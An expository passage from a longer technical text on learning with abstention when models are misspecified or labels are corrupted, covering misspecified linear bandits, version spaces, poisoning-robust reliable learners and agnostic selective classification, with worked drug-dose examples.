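Researchers who study bandits have worked out how this error grows with the number of weights. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses among k actions and sees the reward of each action it tries. In a linear bandit, each action has a known vector of d features, and the learner assumes that rewards are a linear function of them. In a misspecified linear bandit, rewards are only within D of such a function. A bandit learner cannot output ⊥, but trying an action resembles a KWIK abstention because the learner gives something up to see one true value.

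*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) begins with the case where rewards have no noise. The learner gives each action *a* a weight ρ(*a*), with the weights summing to 1, and tries only the actions with positive weight. It then fits a linear function to their rewards by weighted least squares.

Let G be the sum of ρ(*a*)*aa*ᵀ over all actions, and let Δ(*a*) be the gap between the true reward of *a* and the linear function that comes within D of the truth everywhere. At any action *b*, the fitted function differs from that linear function by

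Σ ρ(*a*) Δ(*a*) *b*ᵀG⁻¹*a*.

Since no gap exceeds D, this is at most D times the weighted average of |*b*ᵀG⁻¹*a*|. That average is at most the root mean square of *b*ᵀG⁻¹*a* under the same weights, which equals √(*b*ᵀG⁻¹*b*). The prediction at *b* is therefore off by at most D(1 + √(*b*ᵀG⁻¹*b*)), where the extra D accounts for the gap at *b*.

The quantity *b*ᵀG⁻¹*b* measures how far *b* lies outside the range of the actions the learner has tried. If those actions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) with equal weights, the quantity is 40,000 at *b* = (0, 1). Its square root is 200, which gives the earlier error of 201D. If the actions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal weights, the quantity is 2 at every *b* of length 1, and the error is at most about 2.41D.

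A 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that some choice of weights ρ keeps *b*ᵀG⁻¹*b* at or below d for all actions at once. To keep the number of trials small, Lattimore and colleagues use weights that raise this bound to 2d but are positive on at most 4d log log d + 16 actions. Every prediction is then within D(1 + √(2d)) of the truth. If the learner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, that action's reward is at most 2D(1 + √(2d)) below the best action's. Neither the error nor the number of trials depends on the number of actions, k.

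### Greater accuracy can require trying almost everything

The factor √d looks like something a better algorithm might remove. Lattimore and colleagues show that removing it can be extremely expensive, using a construction from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*

Suppose one action out of about a million has reward 3D and all the others have reward 0. To find an action less than 3D worse than the best, the learner has to find that action. If the features carried no information, it would have to try about half of the actions on average.

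A linear function can come within D of these rewards whichever action pays. In 1,000 dimensions, we can choose more than a million unit vectors so that any two have an inner product of at most 1/3 in absolute value. Let these be the actions' feature vectors, and let the weights be 3D times the feature vector of the paying action. The linear function then gives that action its true reward, 3D × 1 = 3D. It gives every other action a value of at most 3D × 1/3 = D in absolute value, where the true reward is 0. Because this works for any paying action, a learner that sees a reward of 0 at one action can rule out only that action.

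For d = 1,000, the theorems give these numbers of trials:

| Rewards | Shortfall from the best action | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly linear | 0 | 1,000 are enough |
| Within D of linear | less than 2D | about 18 trillion on average, for some features |
| Within D of linear | less than 3D | about 530,000 on average, for some features |
| Within D of linear | about 92D | about 7,750 are enough, for any features |

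The lower limit on trials falls quickly as the learner accepts a larger shortfall. For d = 1,000, the limit is only 74 trials at a shortfall of 5D, so these results don't settle how many trials are needed for shortfalls between about 5D and 92D. They do show that no method can keep the shortfall to a small fixed multiple of D with few trials for all feature sets.

How hard a problem is depends on its features. According to Lattimore and colleagues, vectors chosen at random from the unit sphere have a reasonable chance of producing the hard case, but other feature sets are easy. For a given feature set and a learner that may try q actions, they define a number λ that measures how much a linear function can grow away from the tried actions. It is the largest value that a linear function can reach on the other actions while staying between −1 and 1 on the tried ones, when the q actions are chosen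 to make that value as small as possible. With q trials, a learner can't guarantee to predict every reward with an error below D(1 + λ), but it can guarantee any error limit above D(1 + 2λ). If the only actions are (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (0, 1), and the learner may try two, λ is 1.01. Trying (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) would instead give a value of 200.

### Why average error behaves differently

This growth with dimension comes from requiring accuracy at every input. Lattimore and colleagues contrast it with ordinary supervised learning, where training and test inputs come from the same distribution and only the average error counts. Under mild conditions, least squares with n examples then has an average squared error of order d/n + D². The first term vanishes as n grows, and the second has no factor that grows with d. The fitted function can still be badly wrong at some inputs, as long as they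 are rare. A KWIK learner can't rely on this, because the environment may present exactly those inputs.

In the average-error setting, knowing the form of the misspecification can make it possible to remove its effect. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study how to learn a reward function from numerical ratings, such as scores for several answers to the same prompt. They assume that the true reward is a function in the class plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. When a learner fits the ratings directly, their error bound contains a misspecification term that does not shrink with more data. A learner that fits the differences between ratings of two answers to the same prompt avoids this term, because the prompt-only part of the reward cancels. For linear classes, the second method isn't always better, since taking differences can make the estimates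 noisier. It also doesn't remove errors in how the class compares two answers to the same prompt.

### Errors over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions, and small errors can make the search for a good sequence exponentially long. Du and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of an action, which is the total reward expected after taking it. They show that in tasks of T steps, such an agent may need exponentially many attempts in T, even if linear functions of its d features approximate the values under every policy with an error of order √(T/d). This holds when the environment has no randomness and the agent knows where every action leads, so only the rewards are unknown.

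The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know in advance which situations it needs to be accurate about. If the data distribution were fixed, the same assumptions would allow learning from a moderate number of examples. Du and colleagues also prove an exponential lower bound for a case where the best policy is exactly a linear function of the features, with a clear margin between the best action and the others. So realizability of the policy alone can be insufficient for reinforcement learning.

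An earlier algorithm learned action values efficiently by relying on a KWIK learner as a component, but Du and colleagues point out that in general nobody knew how to build that component in practice.

Few samples are again enough if larger errors are allowed. Lattimore and colleagues assume a simulator that lets the agent try any action in any situation. If linear functions come within D of the action values for every policy, their algorithm finds a policy that falls short of the best by an amount of order D√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and d = 100, this is of order 1,000D. Rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 10 at this discount, so the guarantee is informative only if D is well below 0.01, depending on the constant. They believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² can't be improved.

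*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound for a learner that can ask an expert what to do. The expert's advice can save many queries if the expert's policy belongs to the learner's class of policies. Otherwise, the learner may need a number of queries proportional to a measure of the class's complexity, whether it queries the expert or a simulator. In the example behind the proof, the expert acts optimally and some policy in the class earns the same reward. The class therefore has no approximation error in reward, but the advice still loses its usual benefit because the expert's own policy is outside the class.

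### Collecting rewards with a wrong model

A bandit learner often has to earn rewards while it learns, as when a website chooses which article to show. The usual measure is its regret compared with always choosing the best action. For noisy rewards within D of linear, the method of Lattimore and colleagues keeps the expected regret over n rounds to at most a constant times

√(dn log(nk)) + Dn√d log n.

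The first term comes from learning the weights and grows more slowly than n, so its average per round shrinks toward zero. The second term comes from misspecification and grows at least in proportion to n. With D = 0.01 and d = 100, it is 0.1 per round, ignoring the constant and the logarithm, however long the learner runs.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), Bogunovic and Krause proved in 2021 that regret in a closely related setting must include a term of order Dn, up to logarithmic factors. The 2025 paper replaces the uniform limit D with one that allows the model to be further off for actions that are far from the best. The model then has to be most accurate near the best action. This helps a learner that only has to choose well, but a KWIK learner must also make accurate predictions for bad actions.

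Knowing D also helps in these problems, though not all of them require it. The elimination method of Lattimore and colleagues works without D, and knowing D removes only the factor log n from the second term. Lattimore and colleagues also show that LinUCB, a standard algorithm for problems where the available actions change from round to round, can fail under misspecification. Their repair widens LinUCB's margins of uncertainty, but it requires knowing D, and they left open whether an algorithm could do as well without it.

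D has a similar role in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The task is to find every action whose reward is within ε of the best, as when a company in early drug discovery wants a list of all promising compounds. If the learner knows a limit on D, it can add D√d to its margin of error and still benefit from the linear model. Without such a limit, the linear model doesn't help, because the learner can't reliably use the results for some compounds to predict the others.

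## What wrong labels do to a version space

The enumeration algorithm never answers wrongly if H contains the true function and every label is correct. In most of the examples so far, the labels were correct and H was too narrow. An abstaining learner can also give wrong answers without warning when H contains the true function but a few labels are wrong.

### One wrong label deletes the true hypothesis

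In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. The method finds every rule consistent with the examples without backtracking. The drawback is that once a wrong label has deleted the true rule, as the clerk's mistake about the patient on 7 mg did, no later example can bring it back.

Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, credit Mitchell with the idea of storing a version space compactly as its most general and most specific members. For the threshold rules on drug doses, these are the rules with the lowest and the highest surviving values of *a*. A label of 0 ("does not help") at dose x rules out every value up to x, which can only raise the lowest value. A label of 1 ("helps") at x rules out every value above x, which can only reduce the highest. If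 a wrong label pushes either limit past the true threshold, later labels cannot move it back.

If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the true hypothesis stays in the version space after m labels with probability (1 − η)ᵐ. For η = 1%, this is about 50% after 69 labels and about 0.7% after 500. For η = 0.1%, it is about 61% after 500 labels. The bar owner's enumeration learner may need up to 379 labels to find the instigator and the peacemaker. If the owner misremembers 1% of evenings, the true pair has about a 2% chance of remaining after that many labels.

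### Empty version spaces and wrong ones

Once a wrong label has removed the true hypothesis, the version space may become empty, which the learner can detect. But if some wrong hypotheses remain, the learner sees nothing unusual.

Suppose the drug helps at every dose from 6 mg up, so the true rule is a = 6. The learner asks about three doses, and the clerk gets the last one wrong:

| Dose | Recorded label | True label | Rules left |
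|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 0 | 0 | a = 3 to 11 |
| 9 mg | 1 | 1 | a = 3 to 9 |
| 4 mg | 1 | 0 | a = 3 and 4 |

The two remaining rules both wrongly predict that 4 and 5 mg help, and they disagree only about 3 mg. If that dose comes up, the learner abstains, gets the correct label 0, and settles on a = 4.

A correct label for 5 mg would empty the version space, but the learner never requests one because the two rules agree about 5 mg.

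A learner that gets a label for every patient would probably detect the conflict. If all ten doses are equally common and the later labels are correct, each new patient has a 1 in 5 chance of being on 4 or 5 mg, so ten more patients would expose the conflict with probability 89%. This would reveal that something is wrong, but the learner would have no hypotheses left to answer with.

In an early attempt to make version spaces more tolerant, Hirsh proposed in *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* to keep hypotheses that miss some of the data by a small amount. He assumed that a small change to the description of any bad example would turn it into a good one. In the drug study, the clerk might record the outcome correctly but misread the dose by up to 2 mg. The label 1 at 4 mg then shows only that some dose between 2 and 6 mg helped, so a is at most 6. With the same allowance for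 the other two labels, the rules from a = 2 to a = 6 survive, including the true one. The learner now abstains on 2, 3, 4 and 5 mg, and its other answers are correct.

If the learner allows for a misreading of only 1 mg, the rules from a = 2 to a = 5 survive, and it wrongly answers that 5 mg helps. So it needs a reliable limit on the error, just as the tolerant KWIK learner needs a reliable limit on D. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) makes this approach part of a more general method, which builds a version space for each piece of information and intersects them.

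### Averaging out random noise

KWIK learners for noisy data avoid the problem by never eliminating a hypothesis because of a single label. In the coin problem of Li and colleagues, the 185 flips for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 come from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of T independent flips is off by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²T), and setting this equal to δ gives the KWIK bound, T = (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ). The number of flips is more sensitive to ε than to δ, since halving ε to 0.05 raises it to 738, while cutting δ to a tenth raises it only to 300.

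For more complicated classes, noise can raise the bound on abstentions much more. A learner of linear functions with d weights abstains at most d times without noise, but the bound that Li and colleagues give with noise is of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound rises from 10 abstentions to the order of 10 million. Balsubramani cites a better bound, of order d/ε² (1,000 here), for an environment that fixes its inputs in advance instead of reacting to the learner. Li and colleagues knew of no bound for the noisy version of their problem about distances from an unknown point, and they left open whether any general method can make a noise-free KWIK algorithm tolerate noise.

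They do have a noisy version of their union algorithm. The original drops a learner after one wrong prediction, which can't work when the labels are coin flips, since a prediction of 0.7 never equals a label of 0 or 1. The noisy union algorithm keeps a score instead. With two learners, it works as follows:

1. If either learner abstains, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and passes the label to the learner that abstained.
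2. If both predict and their predictions are close, it answers with the midpoint.
3. If the predictions are far apart, it outputs ⊥ and adds to each learner's total the squared difference between its prediction and the label.
4. After enough of these disagreements, it drops the learner with the larger total.

Suppose one learner always predicts 0.3, another always predicts 0.7, and the true probability of a label of 1 is 0.7. A label of 1 adds 0.49 to the first learner's total squared error and 0.09 to the second's, and a label of 0 does the reverse. On average, the first learner's total grows by 0.16 more per label than the second's. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 38 labels the chance that the first learner has the smaller total is at most 5%.

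### What averaging takes for granted

The coin learner and the noisy union algorithm tolerate wrong individual labels but still rely on realizability. H must contain the true function, which is now the one that gives the average label for each input.

In the example with 0.3 and 0.7, suppose the true probability is 0.7 for the first hundred inputs and 0.1 for all the others. The algorithm drops the learner that predicts 0.3 and then always answers 0.7, which is off by 0.6 on every input after the first hundred. If the true probability is 0.5 throughout, both learners are wrong. The gap between their totals drifts at random, and the algorithm keeps whichever learner is ahead when it has to choose.

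The labels also have to be correct on average. If a clerk records 80% of the patients on 4 mg as helped when none were, 185 labels will put the learner's estimate within 0.1 of 0.8 with 95% probability. More labels would only make it a more precise estimate of the clerk's error rate.

Standard noise models exclude this case. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) lists several. Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability η, which is less than 1/2. Massart noise allows a different probability for each input, up to a fixed limit below 1/2. Tsybakov noise allows probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2, as long as such inputs are rare. Under all three, the correct label is more likely than the wrong one at almost every input, so a majority vote over enough independent labels finds it. The clerk's error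 rate on 4 mg is above 1/2, so a majority vote there gives the wrong answer.

An adversary can do more damage than random errors with the same number of wrong labels. Suppose a sample contains one label for each of 1,000 evenly spaced doses, and ten are wrong. If the errors are random, they scatter over the whole range, and the threshold that disagrees with the fewest labels is usually very close to the true one. An adversary can instead flip the labels of the ten doses just below the true threshold. A threshold ten places too low then fits every label, and it is the only one in the version space. Repeating the measurements doesn't help if the adversary corrupts the same doses again.

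### A budget for corrupted labels

A learner can still give reliable answers if it knows a limit on how many training examples an adversary has corrupted. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) give each answer with a share of the training data. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if H contains the true function and the adversary has corrupted no more than that share, even if the adversary knew the test input in advance.

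For each input, the learner finds the hypothesis with the fewest training errors among those that predict 0 there, and does the same for those that predict 1. It answers with the label whose best hypothesis makes fewer errors and abstains if there is a tie. If the best hypothesis for the other label makes k errors, the answer is correct as long as the adversary corrupted fewer than k examples. A wrong answer would mean that the true function predicts the other label and so makes at least k errors, all of them on corrupted examples.

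Take one label for each dose from 1 to 10 mg, with a = 6 as the true rule and a wrong label at 4 mg. No threshold fits all ten labels, so the ordinary version space is empty. The new learner still answers at most doses:

| Dose | Fewest errors if it predicts 0 | Fewest errors if it predicts 1 | Output | Corrupted labels it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 mg | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | – |
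| 5 mg | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | – |
| 6 mg | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 mg | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 mg | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

No learner could safely answer at 4 or 5 mg, because the labels fit two explanations equally well. Either a = 6 and the label at 4 mg is wrong, or a = 4 and the label at 5 mg is wrong. Balcan and colleagues generalize this limit. Suppose a hypothesis disagrees with the true one on some input, but the two disagree on at most a fraction 2η of the training examples. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction η of the examples can relabel half of those where the two disagree, and no learner can then tell which is true.

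How often the learner can answer depends on the class and the amount of corruption. Balcan and colleagues consider rules that split a nine-dimensional ball with a flat boundary, where inputs are spread evenly over the ball. If an adversary corrupts 1% of a large enough sample, the learner can answer more than 80% of inputs with a guarantee against that much corruption. At 5% corruption, the lower bound on the share it can answer this way falls below 5%.

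The guarantee does not hold when the model class is wrong. In the earlier example of the drug that helps only from 5 to 8 mg, if all ten labels are correct, the rule a = 5 makes two errors, at 9 and 10 mg. The only rule that predicts 0 at 10 mg is a = 11, which makes four. The learner therefore answers that 10 mg helps, with a guarantee that this is true even if up to three labels are corrupted. The answer is wrong although no labels are corrupted. The training data contain the correct label for 10 mg, but the learner treats it as an error.

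Balcan and colleagues also study the case where no hypothesis is perfect even on uncorrupted data. In this case, they guarantee that the learner errs only where every hypothesis with a low error rate also errs. This guarantee does not help at 10 mg, where all the low-error thresholds are wrong.

A larger class, such as all intervals of doses, would contain the true rule, but it would also force more abstentions. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) states that the guarantee becomes vacuous for very flexible classes, and changes the definition to allow useful answers in such cases.

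### Hostile inputs with correct labels

Other recent work lets an adversary choose inputs but not labels. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of T inputs, some drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the rest inserted by an adversary. The learner never finds out which are which. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only on an input from the distribution.

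The motivating example is a processor that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start the next instructions early. The program later evaluates the condition, which reveals the correct branch, so it is reasonable to assume that the labels are correct. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that H contains the true function.

Under these assumptions, the cautious learner from the earlier sections makes no mistakes, but it may abstain on too many ordinary inputs. The new algorithms therefore sometimes answer while hypotheses in the version space still disagree. When the learner knows the distribution, the algorithm of Blanchard and colleagues measures the remaining disagreement. It abstains only if both labels would each leave more than three quarters of that disagreement. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least a quarter.

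The number starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ, where β is a setting of the algorithm and d is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. The number never falls below 1, because the true function is always in the version space. The learner therefore makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. Threshold rules have d = 1, so with a million inputs and β = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2.

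One wrong label can break this argument. If the learner predicts correctly and then receives a wrong label, it treats its prediction as a mistake and deletes every hypothesis that made the same prediction, including the true one. The number of remaining hypotheses can then fall to zero, and the limit on mistakes no longer holds.

When the learner doesn't know the distribution, the problem is harder even with perfect labels. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* proves that for some classes with d = 1, mistakes and counted abstentions together must be of order √T. For a million inputs, the proof divides the stream into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block shows a new group of inputs, of which about one in 1,000 is positive, and only one block, chosen at random, comes from the real distribution. An abstention therefore counts with probability about 1/1,000, and a prediction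 is wrong with similar probability. Whatever the learner does, its expected loss is of order 1/1,000 per input and order 1,000 over the stream. For general d, Blanchard and colleagues give an algorithm whose total is of order √(dT) and prove that this is the best possible order when the adversary fixes its inputs in advance.

Heinzler combines inserted inputs with random label noise for threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1. The learner knows the input distribution and the noise rate η. It abstains wherever the surviving thresholds disagree, and it deletes none of them until it has 16 ln(T)/(1 − 2η)² labels from the middle third of that region. For T = 1 million inputs and η = 10%, this is about 345 labels. It then deletes each threshold whose error rate on these labels exceeds the lowest by more than (1 − 2η)/2, which is 40 percentage points here.

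The true threshold should get only about 10% of the labels wrong, so it is very unlikely to fail this test. Over the whole run, the learner is expected to make at most one more mistake than the true threshold, and its expected abstentions on ordinary inputs grow like (log T)². The number of labels required for each round of deletions rises steeply with the noise, reaching about 22,000 at η = 45%. Heinzler mentions misspecified models as one reason to study noisy labels, but the theorem requires the true rule to be a threshold.

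## Keeping the near-best hypotheses instead of the consistent ones

A learner that deletes a hypothesis after one contradicting label can lose its best hypothesis, either through label noise or because the class is wrong. One remedy is to keep every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest. The learner can then guarantee agreement with the best hypothesis in the class, f*, without assuming realizability, but f* may itself be wrong.

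### The consistent selective strategy

El-Yaniv and Wiener call their cautious learner, which gets m random labeled examples at the start, the consistent selective strategy. It answers only where the whole version space agrees, so it never errs under realizability, and the remaining question is how often it answers. For a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, it abstains on at most a share

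(1/m)(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

of inputs, where N is the number of hypotheses or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. For the eleven threshold rules on ten doses, N is 10. With δ = 0.05, the limit is about 10% after 100 examples and 1% after 1,000.

A set of hypotheses that disagree on more than a share ε of inputs can all remain after training only if all m training inputs miss the region of disagreement, because any label inside that region eliminates at least one of them. For a given set, this has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2ᴺ sets, and adding up their probabilities proves the bound.

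Infinite classes have no such general guarantee, even when they contain the true hypothesis. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two separate arcs in the plane, one for each label, and let H be all straight-line boundaries. After any finite sample, the boundaries consistent with the sample agree only inside polygons whose corners lie on the arcs. Each arc touches its polygon only at those corners, so the learner abstains on essentially every new input.

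When the class is wrong, the strategy usually eliminates every hypothesis. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 only from 0.3 to 0.9, and H contains the threshold rules "1 from t upward". With 20 examples, there is a 12% chance that none lies above 0.9. In that case, some thresholds fit perfectly, and the learner wrongly answers 1 above 0.9. Otherwise, the examples almost certainly include a 0 to the right of a 1, which no threshold fits, so the version space is empty. Balsubramani gives this possibility as one reason to relax the strategy.

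### The low-error selective strategy

El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* keeps the rule that the learner answers only where its hypotheses agree, but retains more hypotheses. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) develop the method further in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* and call it the low-error selective strategy, or LESS.

1. The learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error, f̂. (A hypothesis's training error is the share of training labels it gets wrong.)
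2. It keeps every hypothesis whose training error is at most a fixed margin above that of f̂.
3. On a new input, it gives f̂'s answer if all the hypotheses it kept agree, and outputs ⊥ otherwise.

The margin is

4√(2(d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m),

where d is the VC dimension of H and e is about 2.718. It shrinks roughly like 1/√m.

This margin is wide enough to keep f* with high probability. Let s be half the margin. A standard theorem implies that the training errors of f* and f̂ are unlikely to differ from their true errors by more than s. So f*'s training error is at most its true error plus s. Its true error is at most f̂'s, because f* is the best in the class, and f̂'s true error is at most its training error plus s. So f*'s training error exceeds f̂'s by at most 2s, which is the margin.

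The proof holds even if f* is incorrect, but it assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The KWIK protocol doesn't guarantee this.

The argument from surviving candidates now applies to f*. The learner kept f*, so when all the hypotheses it kept give the same output on an input, that output is f*'s. Wiener and El-Yaniv call a learner pointwise-competitive if every answer it gives matches f*'s. This is stronger than the usual agnostic guarantee, which allows the learner's average error to exceed f*'s by ε. They point out that a pointwise-competitive learner cannot overfit, however rich its class, although it may abstain on every input. When it does answer, it repeats any mistake f* makes.

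### More data and a permanent 10% error

In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, the best threshold is 0.3. It is wrong only above 0.9, so its error is 10%. Moving the threshold slightly in either direction raises the error by the distance moved. LESS therefore keeps the thresholds within one margin of 0.3 and abstains on the inputs between the lowest and highest of them.

Any threshold that outputs 0 somewhere above 0.9 misclassifies every input from 0.3 to 0.9, so its error is at least 60%. Once the margin is below 0.5, LESS drops all of these thresholds, and the remaining ones agree on the wrong answer above 0.9. The table shows the results for δ = 0.05, treating training errors as equal to true errors, which is nearly right for samples this large.

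| Training examples | Margin | Share of inputs answered | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0% | – |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 55% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.076 | 85% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.026 | 95% | 10.5% |

With still more data, coverage approaches 100% and the error approaches 10%, but the error never goes lower. The learner has enough evidence, since about 1,000 of the 10,000 examples in the second row are points above 0.9 labeled 0. LESS uses them only to calculate error rates, and they raise the error rate of every threshold it keeps by the same amount.

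Abstaining raises the error rate among the learner's answers here. All the abstentions are near 0.3, where f* is right, so they remove only correct answers. If the inputs later came only from above 0.9, the learner would never abstain and would always be wrong, while still matching f* on every input.

A larger class solves the problem in this case, but it makes the learner abstain more. If H contains all intervals, f* is the true function, and LESS abstains near 0.3 and 0.9 and is right elsewhere. Intervals have d = 2, which widens the margin, and there are now two uncertain boundaries instead of one. With a million examples, the learner answers 87% of inputs, compared with 95% for the smaller class. With 10,000, it answers only about 4%, compared with 55%.

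### Two good hypotheses that disagree

Misspecification can also make LESS keep abstaining on most inputs, however much data it sees. Suppose the true label is 1 only from 0.3 to 0.65. The threshold 0.3 is wrong on the 35% of inputs above 0.65, and the rule that never answers 1 is wrong on the 35% from 0.3 to 0.65. These two rules tie for best, so both stay in the set. They disagree about every input above 0.3, so LESS always abstains on at least 70% of inputs. When it does answer, it answers 0, which is correct.

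If the interval ends at 0.7 instead, the rule that never answers 1 has an error of 40%, against 30% for the threshold 0.3. With 10,000 examples, the margin is wide enough to keep both rules, and LESS answers only 7% of inputs, all correctly. With 100,000 examples, the margin is narrow enough to exclude the rule that never answers 1. LESS then answers 85% of inputs, and 35% of those answers are wrong. So extra data can turn justified abstentions into wrong answers, because LESS was abstaining only while the data left it unclear which rule was best.

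*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a simple case to show that ties force every pointwise-competitive learner to abstain. The true label is always 0. One hypothesis wrongly answers 1 on the lowest 10% of inputs, and the other does so on the highest 10%, so both have an error of 10%. The learner cannot tell from any finite sample whether they are exactly tied or one is slightly better. It therefore has to match both, which means abstaining on the 20% of inputs where they disagree.

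Wiener and El-Yaniv conclude that a strong majority could not replace unanimity if every answer must match f*. The best hypothesis, f*, may differ from all the others on a single rare input that is missing from the training sample, and any majority vote on that input would contradict f*.

### When coverage grows

The coverage guarantee for LESS needs two conditions. The first, a Bernstein condition, requires a hypothesis almost as good as f* to agree with it on almost all inputs. Specifically, if a hypothesis's error exceeds f*'s by x, the two may differ on at most a fraction β₁x^β₂ of inputs, where β₁ is at least 1 and β₂ is between 0 and 1.

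The second condition limits the size of the region where hypotheses close to f* can disagree. All the hypotheses in a set may each differ from f* on at most a share r of inputs, but they may differ from it in different places, so the region where at least two of them disagree can be much larger than r. The disagreement coefficient, θ, is the largest ratio of the size of that region to r. For thresholds, θ is 2, since one threshold can lie above f* and another below it. For linear boundaries through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, it is at most √d. For many other classes and distributions, it is infinite.

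If both conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ every answer matches f*'s and the coverage is at least

1 − β₁θ(2 × margin)^β₂.

When β₂ is 1, the bound on abstentions shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. When β₂ is 1/2, it takes about sixteen times as many.

The original interval from 0.3 to 0.9 satisfies the first condition with β₁ = 1.4 and β₂ = 1. For a million examples, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 86%, and the actual coverage is about 95%. When the interval ends at 0.65, no constants satisfy the condition, because the rule that never answers 1 has the same error as f* but differs from it on 70% of inputs.

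Wiener and El-Yaniv say that the Bernstein condition holds when labels are not too noisy, for example under Massart noise. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv object that such labels guarantee the condition only if H contains the Bayes classifier, the function that predicts the more likely label at every input. This requirement is realizability with random label noise allowed. The interval ending at 0.65 supports their objection, because the condition fails there even though the labels have no noise. The interval ending at 0.9 shows that the condition can hold when H lacks the Bayes classifier, but a learner can't rely on this.

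Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, identify the same obstacle in learning without abstention. When the class is wrong, many classifiers may fit the data equally well yet disagree on many inputs, which can slow learning even when labels are noise-free. They show that a learner can avoid this slowdown if the penalty for abstaining is slightly lower than the expected penalty for a random guess, but their guarantee applies to average loss, not to individual answers.

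Gelbhart and El-Yaniv remove the Bernstein condition with an improved strategy, ILESS, whose margin is narrower when the training error is low. Its abstention rate is at most θ times

2R + 11A/m + 6√(AR/m),

where R is f*'s error and A is 4d ln(16em/(dδ)). If a threshold rule is exactly right, this limits abstentions to about 0.2% of inputs after a million examples, while LESS would abstain on about 5%. If f* has an error of 10%, the limit never falls below 40% for thresholds. ILESS may answer more often than that, but ties like the one in their example rule out a general guarantee of abstentions below R.

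### Testing disagreement by forcing a label

LESS would be impractical if the learner had to list every hypothesis within the margin. *Agnostic Selective Classification* avoids this by testing one input at a time, using the same comparison as Balcan and colleagues' learner for corrupted labels. The learner fits the training data twice, once with each answer forced on the new input, and abstains if the two lowest training errors are within the margin of each other. Otherwise, every hypothesis that gives the answer with the higher error is outside the margin, so all the hypotheses within the margin agree on the input.

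El-Yaniv and Wiener call the difference between the two training errors the disbelief index. A high index means the opposite answer would fit the training data much worse. They also rank inputs by this index, so a user can choose how many to answer, starting with the highest.

An answer with a high index can still be wrong. For the interval from 0.3 to 0.9, the index at 0.35 is about 0.05, since moving the threshold past 0.35 adds little error. From 0.8 upward the index is 0.5, its highest value. If a user answers only the 20% of inputs with the highest index, those from 0.8 to 1, half of the answers are wrong, compared with 10% if the user answers every input.

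The same test can decide which labels to request. Active-ILESS requests a label only where its remaining hypotheses disagree and uses the label they agree on elsewhere. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, who introduced the algorithm, prove that low abstention and large savings in labels go together. In the interval example, though, the algorithm would eventually stop requesting labels for inputs above 0.9 and record its own label of 1 for them. The threshold 0.3 would then seem to fit later batches almost perfectly. Active-ILESS would still find f*, but its data would no longer show the 10% error.

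### Experiments with medical data

With noisy labels, finding the linear boundary with the lowest training error is computationally hard in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore approximated it with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting boundaries. To force a label on a new input, they added the input with that label to the training data and gave it ten times the combined weight of all the other examples. Because the index varied a lot between samples, they took the median over eleven resampled training sets.

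Wiener and El-Yaniv tested the disbelief index on six medical data sets, using 100 training examples each and averaging results over 500 random splits. They compared it with a method that abstains on inputs close to the boundary. With linear boundaries, the disbelief index had a clear advantage on five data sets, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on the sixth, which was about hepatitis. On the Pima data set, the comparison method's error never fell below 8% at any coverage, while the error with the disbelief index fell steadily to zero as coverage fell. On the data set about survival after breast cancer surgery, the index had an advantage over a wide range of coverage. With curved boundaries, it had a significant advantage on all six data sets.

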